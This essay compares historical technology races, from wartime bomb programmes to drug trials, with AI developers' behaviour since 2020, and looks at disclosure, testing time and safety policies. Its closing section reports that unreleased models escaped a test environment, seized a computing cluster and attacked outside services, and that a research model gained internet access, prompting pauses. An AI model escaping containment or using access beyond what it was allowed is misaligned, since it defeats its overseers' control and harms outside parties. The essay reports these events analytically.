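In February 1942 a German Army report estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of material. This was close to the American estimate from three months earlier, yet Germany did not start a full-scale effort to build a bomb. Its physicists kept researching reactors, and by a common estimate the whole programme cost about a thousandth of what the Americans spent.

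The historian Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), argues that the Army made a practical decision, because its officials accepted that a bomb was possible in principle but expected the war to end before anybody could finish one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he dropped the idea after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years.

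Other historians put more weight on the physicists themselves. Thomas Powers suggests that Werner Heisenberg, the best-known of them, held the project back on purpose, while Paul Lawrence Rose argues that Heisenberg misunderstood how a bomb would work. The evidence does not fit any of these accounts neatly. British intelligence secretly recorded Heisenberg and his colleagues in captivity in August 1945. After hearing about Hiroshima, he first calculated a critical mass of about a ton, but he gave a much better account about a week later.

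On Walker's reading, the two governments had similar information about feasibility but differed in what they could afford and how long they thought they had. A developer gains little from a wartime weapon it expects to finish after the war ends. The Germans also seem to have had little fear of losing a race, since the same recordings show how much the American success surprised them. Germany's decision is only partly an example of a developer quitting after bad news, because the bad news was about timing and cost rather than feasibility.

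### What the rivals learned about each other

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was far from building a bomb. The American bomb project did not slow down, though it could have if fear of Germany had been the only reason to hurry. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, but almost nobody followed him.

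Einstein, who had no part in the project after his early letters, took the news differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail. (They describe this as a letter to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945; Einstein said it to *Newsweek* in 1947.)

There are good reasons why a wide lead didn't slow this race. The government had already built most of the factories, the war with Japan continued, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. The government wanted the bomb itself, and soon, so losing its closest rival removed only one of its motives.

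The Soviet Union greatly accelerated its bomb project after the American one succeeded. David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes a small project that began during the war, after the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals and urged Stalin to act. Soviet spies supplied extensive technical detail, but Stalin did not make the bomb a top priority until after Hiroshima. Two weeks after the bombing, he put the secret-police chief, Lavrentii Beria, in charge of a crash programme, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

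This fits Choi's encouraging effect, in which a rival's success persuades the follower that the task is possible. But Hiroshima also showed the weapon's diplomatic value, and the end of the war freed people and materials. Since Soviet scientists already had much of the technical evidence from spies, the bombing may have mattered mainly because it convinced politicians.

### Care before the Trinity test

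In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb would set off nuclear fusion in the air or the sea and destroy life on Earth. J. Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who supervised the physics. Compton wrote in his memoirs that they agreed to continue work on the bomb only if calculations gave a firm assurance that this couldn't happen. Hans Bethe soon found that it was extremely unlikely, and the work continued.

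According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Teller and others remained worried until after the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. They suggest that the government favoured speed over safety partly because it was uncertain about German progress. That may be true of the project as a whole, but there is little evidence of it in how this worry was handled. A few theorists could do the calculations while everybody else carried on, so checking barely delayed the project. Nobody knows whether the government would have stopped if the answer had been less reassuring.

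Radioactive fallout is a better check on the prediction, because precautions against it could have delayed the bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, wanted a result before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam on 17 July, and the Trinity test took place the day before. Five days later, the project's chief medical officer, Stafford Warren, advised Groves that another test of that size should be held only where nobody lived within 150 miles, but people had been living much closer than that to Trinity. The deadline plausibly made the organisers accept more risk, although there was no slower American programme to compare theirs with.

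### The hydrogen bomb before and after 1951

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists led by Oppenheimer advised the American government against an all-out effort to build one. They had moral objections and doubted the bomb's military value, but they gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of success within five years.

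Truman overruled them in January 1950. Over the following months, Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated that the existing design would need far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than its supporters had assumed, and later work made the design look even less promising. The United States kept the programme going despite this bad news about one approach because it feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and the outbreak of the Korean War in June reinforced that fear.

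In March 1951 Teller and Ulam described a new design that used radiation from an atomic explosion to compress the fusion fuel. At a meeting in Princeton that June, several scientists who had opposed the crash programme supported building a test device. Oppenheimer later testified that the new plan was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". The United States exploded the device in November 1952, with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT.

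The design clearly shifted effort from one approach to another, but it is harder to say how much it raised the total, since Truman had committed the country a year earlier. The change in the scientists' attitude is better evidence of the design's effect. Oppenheimer said that once the method was clear, the remaining questions were about what to do with the weapon after they had it. Some of the scientists had objected to the weapon itself in 1949, and solving the engineering problem did not answer that objection. But they had also lost the political argument by the time the method was clear, so they had little to lose by dropping their opposition.

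In March 1954, a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo yielded the equivalent of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million or so, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. A programme that was not racing could have made the same mistake, so the accident is weak evidence that racing reduced care.

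### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. American engineers already knew that a satellite was possible, but the public learned from the launch that the Soviet Union was ahead and that its rockets were powerful enough to carry a warhead to the United States. Within a year, the American government had created a space agency and a military research agency, and Congress had passed a large programme to support science education.

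The news also encouraged haste. The navy's Vanguard team had planned a test launch for December, which the White House turned into a public attempt to answer Sputnik. The rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press.

For the next few years many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles. American intelligence corrected this in September 1961, when a new estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. In the models, a leader that discovers it is far ahead can ease off. The United States instead went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed such a large force.

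News of being behind raised effort within months, but news of being ahead did little to lower it. Domestic politics is one likely reason, since the air force wanted far more missiles than it got and Kennedy had campaigned on closing the missile gap. The size of the lead in 1961 was also a poor guide to its size in 1965. And a missile race has no finish line, so the leader couldn't slow down and still be sure of winning.

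The Soviet Union knew it was behind, and its efforts to catch up led to one of the worst accidents of the period. In October 1960, engineers under pressure to test a new missile before the anniversary of the Revolution worked on it while it stood fully fuelled on the pad. It ignited and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the missile forces. Followers behave this way in the models where they can gain by taking less care, but this is only one accident.

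### Superconductors and cold fusion

Two rushes in physics, about two years apart, began in much the same way and ended very differently.

Before 1986 most physicists doubted that superconductivity could exist at temperatures much higher than 23 degrees above absolute zero, the record since 1973. Bednorz and Müller's report of superconductivity at 35 degrees attracted little attention until a group in Tokyo confirmed it in late 1986. In early 1987 a team from Houston and Alabama reached about 93 degrees. That March, some 2,000 people tried to get into the American Physical Society session in New York that Dosis and Muthoo mention, and the talks lasted until after three in the morning.

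The discovery also made success more valuable, not just more feasible. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 kelvin, so the new materials could work with a cheap coolant instead of expensive liquid helium. Laboratories could also mix and bake the ceramics with ordinary equipment. This low cost of entry is probably why the response was so quick, and an equally important finding in a field that needs expensive equipment might have drawn far fewer people. Researchers seem to have become less careful, though without causing harm. Physicists joked about "unidentified superconducting objects" because so many groups announced superconductivity at higher temperatures that others couldn't reproduce.

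In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. According to Hussain, they went public without verifying the first experiment because they feared a rival team. The rival was Steven Jones's group at Brigham Young University, an hour's drive away, though Hussain places it in Italy.

The state of Utah set aside \$5 million for cold fusion. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, but most of the attempts failed. Physicists presented strong evidence against the claim at a Baltimore meeting in May, and in November a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence for it. Utah's cold fusion institute closed in 1991. A few believers kept working on it at a low level, which is the pattern Hussain wanted to explain.

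The initial surge shows that a claim can attract effort without being true, if people believe it and can test it cheaply. Much of that effort went into checking the claim rather than racing, and the checking ended the episode quickly. Of these cases, cold fusion is also the clearest example of a nearby rival leading people to skip a check. The damage was mostly to reputations, since the experiment posed little danger to anyone else.

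### Protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines how often competition reduces care, which individual stories can't show. It studies 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind, from a public database where structural biologists deposit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each entry has objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve.

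To estimate how promising each protein looked before anybody had solved its structure, they predicted its citations from features such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Then they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

Promising proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without racing. So Hill and Stein made a second comparison, with structural-genomics groups. These publicly funded teams were meant to cover many kinds of protein, and they published only about a fifth of their structures. Difficulty should lower the quality of their work too, but fear of losing a race should affect them less.

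| Promising compared with unpromising proteins | Ordinary laboratories | Extra difference compared with structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race with another team | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% | Not estimated |
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | About 2½ months shorter | More than 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

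The structural-genomics groups took slightly longer over promising proteins, while ordinary laboratories worked faster on them. For unpromising proteins, both produced work of similar quality. The quality result also holds when Hill and Stein compare projects by the same lead scientist, so it is unlikely to arise just because careless scientists choose promising proteins. The speed result is no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

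A survey experiment randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers in several fields. Those who thought competition was intense expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

The biologists cut quality even though losing was not a disaster for them. An earlier paper by Hill and Stein, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), found that teams beaten to a structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. If a moderate penalty reduces care this much, a winner-take-all race could reduce it more.

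The study's relevance to AI is limited in two ways. First, it compares more and less promising targets, but does not follow what happens when news changes a target's promise. Second, it measures quality rather than safety. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, at an estimated cost of \$2.3 to \$6.6 billion since 1971, whereas redoing the work would not undo a catastrophe.

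### Companies that did not seem to race

If drug companies respond to each other as racing models predict, their spending on the same kind of drug should rise together. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson tested this with confidential records from ten large drug companies, five American and five European, that did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered 20 years of spending on narrowly defined programmes, such as drugs of one type for high blood pressure. Cockburn describes the study in a chapter of OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999).

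The best predictor of a company's spending on a programme was what it had spent the year before. Its spending had no correlation with rivals' spending in Cockburn's account, and a weak one according to the paper's abstract. A company whose competitors were 10 per cent more productive than average, measured by important patents per dollar, was itself about 2 per cent more productive, so rivals' success did not use up the opportunities. Companies seem to have learned from each other, as with the American firms whose patents came out earlier.

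This is good evidence that firms don't match each other's spending dollar for dollar. It is weaker evidence on whether good news makes them race. To isolate reactions between rivals, Cockburn and Henderson first accounted for events that would affect every company, such as the publication of a scientific paper that became one of the hundred most cited of its year. If a discovery led all ten companies to spend more, this method would treat the increase as a shared response to science rather than racing.

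Cockburn adds other reasons for caution. Correlation would also be low if companies gave up when a rival had a long head start. The sample of ten companies is small, and the study covers only drug discovery, not the expensive trials that follow. Drug research also offers many prizes, so a company that is second with one drug may still do well. Programme funding usually changes slowly, over three to five years, which would hide any quick reaction.

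The disk drive industry looks more like a race. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after controlling for technological opportunity, limited financing, and firms entering or leaving. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when many new firms were entering. In both cases, a firm has less reason to watch a particular rival.

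This supports the models in which followers try harder over those in which they reduce their effort. But Lerner measured innovation, and a follower can often improve its product by adopting what the leader has already shown to work, so followers may have innovated more without spending more. Everybody in the industry also knew better drives were possible, so the study is about the effect of a firm's position in the race and can't show what happens when doubts about feasibility disappear.

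### When a rival's drug fails

Bad news is easier to study in drug trials, because companies announce failures on known dates. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. He asked whether a company became more likely to drop its own project in the two quarters after a rival dropped one. To separate the effect of the news from the normal course of a project, he compared projects that had just received such news with others of the same age, for the same disease, that had not.

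| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change |

When a close rival's drug fails, a company loses a competitor but also gets evidence that the mechanism their drugs share doesn't work. The second effect was much stronger. When the failed drug worked by a different mechanism, the failure only affected competition, and on average companies ignored it. In markets with few competitors, however, they became less likely to give up, as we would expect if a rival's departure makes the prize larger.

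Two similar drugs might fail within months of each other for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. This is less likely because Krieger found no rise in exits during the three quarters before the rival's announcement. The response to the closest failures came almost entirely within six months.

Although the rate at which companies dropped projects more than doubled after a close rival's failure, the great majority of projects survived, because companies dropped only about 1.2 per cent of phase II projects in an average quarter. Failures in phase II had no apparent effect on projects in the final phase of trials, probably because the companies running them already had better evidence of their own. Krieger estimates that without learning from rivals' failures, companies would have run phase II projects for 3.7 per cent more time in total, at a cost of more than \$2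 billion. They may well have spent the savings on other drugs, so bad news about one approach need not have lowered total effort.

### Effort after good news, exit after bad

Effort rose after good news in the American and Soviet bomb programmes, in superconductivity and, for a few months, in cold fusion. These episodes are well known partly because so many people rushed in, and people rarely write about good news that changed nobody's plans. Other causes also contributed to the rise in every case except perhaps cold fusion, so these episodes support the direction of the prediction but can't be used to measure the size of the effect.

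The evidence that people abandon projects after bad news is better, because Krieger's sample is large and he could compare similar projects with and without the news. Cold fusion also fits this pattern. Germany in 1942 fits only partly, and the American hydrogen bomb programme of 1950 is a counterexample, because fear of a rival kept it going after its design began to fail.

The evidence is thinnest on safety. Only Hill and Stein measured care across a large sample, and they did so through the accuracy of protein structures. The weapons programmes left records of accidents and near misses, and memoirs by worried participants, but there is no slower programme to compare them with.

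## Checking the prediction against AI developers since 2020

AI developers have left a more precise record than the bomb programmes did. Model release dates are public, and the largest companies report their capital spending every quarter. Since 2020, six pieces of news have each partly settled a question that mattered to developers, so we can compare what rivals did before and after each one.

This comparison can show whether, how soon and in which direction rivals changed course after the news, but not whether the news caused the change. Krieger could compare drug projects for which there had just been bad news with similar projects for which there hadn't, but every AI developer heard about ChatGPT in the same week. Chips, customer demand and investment were also changing throughout the period.

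The table shows capital spending, in billions of dollars, from the companies' annual reports. This spending covers much besides AI. OpenAI publishes no such accounts, so the table roughly estimates its spending by adding its yearly revenue and losses. Those figures come from *OpenAI Is Losing & Will Continue to Lose*, for which the blogger suisuss collected them from leaks and press reports.

| Year | Alphabet (Google) | Meta | Microsoft (year to June) | OpenAI, all spending |
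|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 13.9 | – |
| 2020 | 22.3 | 15.7 | 15.4 | – |
| 2021 | 24.6 | 19.2 | 20.6 | – |
| 2022 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 23.9 | 0.6 |
| 2023 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 28.1 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | 52.5 | 39.2 | 44.5 | 8.7 |
| 2025 | 91.4 | 72.2 | 64.6 | 21 |

### The scaling laws of 2020

In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Ten times the computing power, allocated well, cut the loss by about 11 per cent. A developer could now estimate how much a bigger model would lower the loss before paying to train it.

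OpenAI's largest language model in 2019 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Rivals took about a year to announce models of that size. Huawei described one with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, and the Korean company Naver described one with 204 billion in May. DeepMind followed with a model of 280 billion parameters in December, and Google with one of 540 billion in April 2022.

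Effort therefore moved in the predicted direction, though slowly. The change does not appear in the table, because training GPT-3 probably cost only a few million dollars. Rivals also had other reasons to build large models. GPT-3 could do things that no curve had predicted, and its example may have persuaded more people than the paper did. Models had been growing for years, and Microsoft had already invested \$1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019.

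Several rivals also copied a mistake from the 2020 paper, which advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on making models larger rather than on training them with more text. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that, for the same computing power, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on much more text beat the one with 280 billion.

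The finding also helped to create a competitor. The paper's two lead authors were Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, and kube-dojo's *The Scaling Laws* lists Amodei as a co-author. All three left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Keeping a result unpublished doesn't stop employees from leaving and using what they know to start a competitor.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within a month, *The New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth \$10 billion. Google and Microsoft presented their own chatbots a day apart in the second week of February. Anthropic opened its model Claude to customers in March, and Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

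The rush that followed ChatGPT's release is a poor test of the prediction, because ChatGPT resolved little uncertainty about the technology. Google had shown a similar chatbot in 2021 but had kept it from the public. Rivals learned instead how many people wanted to use one. That made the prize look bigger, and a bigger prize raises effort in almost every model of a race, whatever the developers know about feasibility.

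The spending figures also don't look like an immediate rush. In 2023 Alphabet's capital spending rose by 3 per cent and Meta's fell by 12 per cent. In 2024 Alphabet's rose by 63 per cent and Meta's by 40 per cent. Data centres take time to build, and Nvidia couldn't make enough of its best chips in 2023. That year the companies mostly moved people and chips from other work to language models, as we would expect from Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, in which the supply of researchers is fixed. OpenAI's own spending rose about sixfold in 2023, but its revenue rose from \$28 million to \$1.6 billion, so much of the extra money must have gone on serving customers.

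Fear of rivals also played a part before ChatGPT's release. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in February 2023 that OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT out partly because its executives worried that another company would release a chatbot first. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but held it back until a competitor had shown the public something similar. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic explained that it began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

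### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by trial and error to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and more time to reason. It did not publish the method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked but very little about how it worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, and Alibaba previewed one the following week. Google followed in December and Anthropic in February 2025.

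Ten weeks is probably too short for the announcement to explain everything. DeepSeek had already published the training technique it would use in February 2024, and reports of a secret reasoning project at OpenAI had circulated since November 2023. Laboratories may have used the announcement to decide which of their existing projects to back.

Developers also had a reason to move away from pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", and companies turning to reasoning instead. Good news about reasoning and bad news about pretraining would both have pushed developers toward reasoning at the same time, so we can't tell from the shift which mattered more.

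Test scores don't separate the causes either. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. But it found no acceleration in a separate index built from a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. Some of the progress may also have come from higher spending. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) point out that developers achieved much of their progress on advanced tests only by using costlier models.

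Developers also didn't all accelerate at the same time. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. If both accelerations came from training models to reason, Anthropic needed about a year longer to get the full benefit, although it had a reasoning model on sale within six months. This suggests that learning that a technique works is only a small part of catching up with the developer that used it first.

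### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its full reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. This time anyone could download the model, and a paper explained how it was trained. DeepSeek had also reported that the final training run of R1's base model cost about \$5.6 million, not counting the preceding research.

Investors took this as bad news for chipmakers because it seemed that developers would need fewer chips, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost \$600 billion of its market value. But developers planned to spend more. In early February Alphabet said it would spend about \$75 billion that year, up from \$52.5 billion the year before, and it ended up spending \$91.4 billion. Later that month Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about \$53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten.

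A cheaper method makes each chip more productive, so there is good reason to buy more. But most of the American plans predated R1. Microsoft had announced \$80 billion of data-centre spending on 3 January, and cloud companies were already short of capacity. Alibaba fits the prediction better, because a published method should help followers most. However, the Chinese government had just signalled warmer support for its technology companies, which may also have influenced Alibaba's plans.

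R1 also affected what the leaders released. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had promised the model for late January in December, before R1 came out, so the date doesn't show a reaction to R1. A week later, OpenAI began to show users more of the model's reasoning. In August it released its first downloadable language models since 2019.

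### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In all of these cases, outsiders have to guess why a developer acted. OpenAI, however, has said that it worked on the Navier–Stokes problem because of rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its proof of blow-up under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, according to the Live Science article *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

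In both accounts, news of progress drew in a rival. They differ over whether OpenAI learned only that somebody was close, or also how they had done it. If a rumour was enough, keeping its methods secret protects a laboratory less than it might expect, because it would also have to hide its success.

The episode is still a weak guide to the race for advanced AI. OpenAI already owned the computers and needed them for less than four days, so acting on the rumour took little money or time. Acting on a rumour about a new way to train models would take far more money and a longer wait. Coming second also didn't discourage Buckmaster and Alpöge, who in November released a proof of blow-up with no outside force.

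### OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's reply

The newest case is Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's measure of loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.7.

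Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 per cent.

Rivals could draw different conclusions from the steep fall, which Cotra and Denain say began in February 2026. If OpenAI has found better ways to pretrain, pretraining can yield further gains and rivals have a reason to invest in it. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case the curve mostly shows OpenAI catching up, and rivals that never had the problem learn little about their own prospects. Mowshowitz reports Ord's worry that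 the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was "responding in kind". This is the clearest reaction to news in the record, and it was a disclosure rather than an increase in effort.

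Kaplan disagreed with Pachocki's proposal that laboratories use loss to agree on limits. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan pointed to OpenAI's own models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, while o3 had a worse loss, about 0.90, but scored 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

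Faisal also reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$ calculations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Rivals may find this more useful than either curve. Like the cost of DeepSeek's training run, it suggests that reaching the frontier takes less computing power than they thought, which could encourage a follower that thought it could not catch up.

No financial accounts yet cover the weeks since Pachocki's post. When they do, a rise in spending will be hard to attribute to the post, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already raised large sums. The newsletter *OpenAI Closes \$122B Round at \$852B Valuation* reported OpenAI's funding earlier in the year. Anthropic raised \$81 billion when it joined the stock market on 19 November, three days before the post. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing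 power may be rising, in which case developers could spend more without increasing their effort.

### What laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its report on GPT-4, in March 2023, left out the size, the hardware and the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". The *Washington Post* reported the same year that Google had told its researchers to share papers only after the company had turned the work into products. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it generally doesn't publish research that would speed up AI capabilities.

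Laboratories became more secretive soon after ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake. This timing fits Song and Zhao's model, in which firms hide an intermediate success when the final prize is large. But the laboratories also gave safety as a reason, and a laboratory that was sincerely worried about misuse would have become more secretive at about the same time.

By contrast, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers released their models for anyone to download. One plausible reason is that developers that are behind have less of a lead to protect and benefit more from outside users and recruits.

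The two loss curves are a partial reversal. They showed rivals how far along the companies were, and Raschka called OpenAI's disclosure "great and rare transparency". But neither company explained how it had lowered its loss.

### How close the developers are

The leading AI developer changes often. On Epoch AI's index, Google DeepMind set a record of 144.6 in March 2025, and OpenAI passed it 16 days later. Google DeepMind retook the lead on 18 November with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1, and OpenAI passed it within 23 days. By March 2026, OpenAI's best score was 158.6.

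The record rose by about 1.25 points a month over that year, so Gemini 3 Pro's margin of 2.8 points equaled a little over two months of progress. Epoch AI's margins of error for Gemini 3 Pro and the model that overtook it overlap, so the developers might not have known for certain who was ahead.

By November 2026 Anthropic had taken the lead on some measures. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored slightly lower than Claude Fable 5.2 on various tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5.2 at 65 that month and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44, though Meta also has a stronger version. Meta spent more than \$70 billion on capital investment in 2025, so money alone doesn't determine the ranking.

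Developers that let anyone download their models are only a little further behind. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. Both figures come from public tests, which may overstate the abilities of models trained with those tests in mind.

These scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. OpenAI's loss chart includes an unreleased model that is ahead of everything it sells. The true gaps could therefore be wider than the gaps in public scores, and rivals that judge by those scores may think the race is closer than it is. In the theoretical models where a narrow gap makes developers cut corners, their behavior depends on how wide they believe the gap is.

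### Figures on safety

No large developer regularly publishes what share of its staff or computing power works on safety, so outsiders can't tell whether the share rose or fell after any of these events. The 5 per cent in Gan's scenario is an assumption. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects companies to spend too little on safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to rivals. This argument is theoretical and doesn't measure what companies actually spend.

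The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team that month, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that year a former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told *Fortune* that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI had left.

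In November 2026, however, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This adds safety work and takes people away from racing, so it should raise safety's share of the work. The size of the increase depends on the size of those teams.

The few reports on testing time are mostly about OpenAI. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and adjustment. The *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that people testing OpenAI's newest models had days, compared with months for earlier testers, and that they blamed the shorter time on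 competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both explanations could be true. A company that releases a model every few weeks changes less each time and can reuse its tests. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. A week of automated tests would have to be very good to find those. The reports fit the prediction that rivals in a close race take less care, but they come from a handful of insiders at one company, and no comparable series exists for the others.

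### Promises that depend on rivals

Several developers have written their response to rivals into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

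Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. It promised to argue for government regulation if it lowered them. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some measures may also depend on whether others adopt them.

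Each company's clause is reasonable on its own, because a firm that keeps expensive safeguards while a rival ignores them may lose customers without making the world much safer. But together the companies resemble the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, who tended to choose unsafe development after their rival had. Under such a policy, learning that a competitor has been careless can lead a company to lower its safety even when its own technology and prospects haven't changed.

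OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the opposite promise, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to advanced AI first (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Under that promise, news that such a rival was far ahead would end the race. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's values are good enough and whether the rival is close, so it can easily keep the promise without ever acting on it. Felstead warns that companies may avoid cooperating on safety for fear of competition law.

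### Pauses, and calls for a slower pace

In 2026 developers began to slow down publicly for the first time. According to the think tank IFP, in July several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

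In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that it now runs frontier training without a live internet connection and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also now requires a review before staff can use a new model and another before the public can.

These pauses are the clearest cases of a developer learning about a danger and reducing its effort. OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, and presumably spent more on safety as a result. But each pause lasted about two weeks or less and ended once the company had dealt with a specific fault. A developer loses little ground by pausing that briefly in a race where the lead changes every few months. A danger that took two years to fix would be a much harder test of whether developers slow down.

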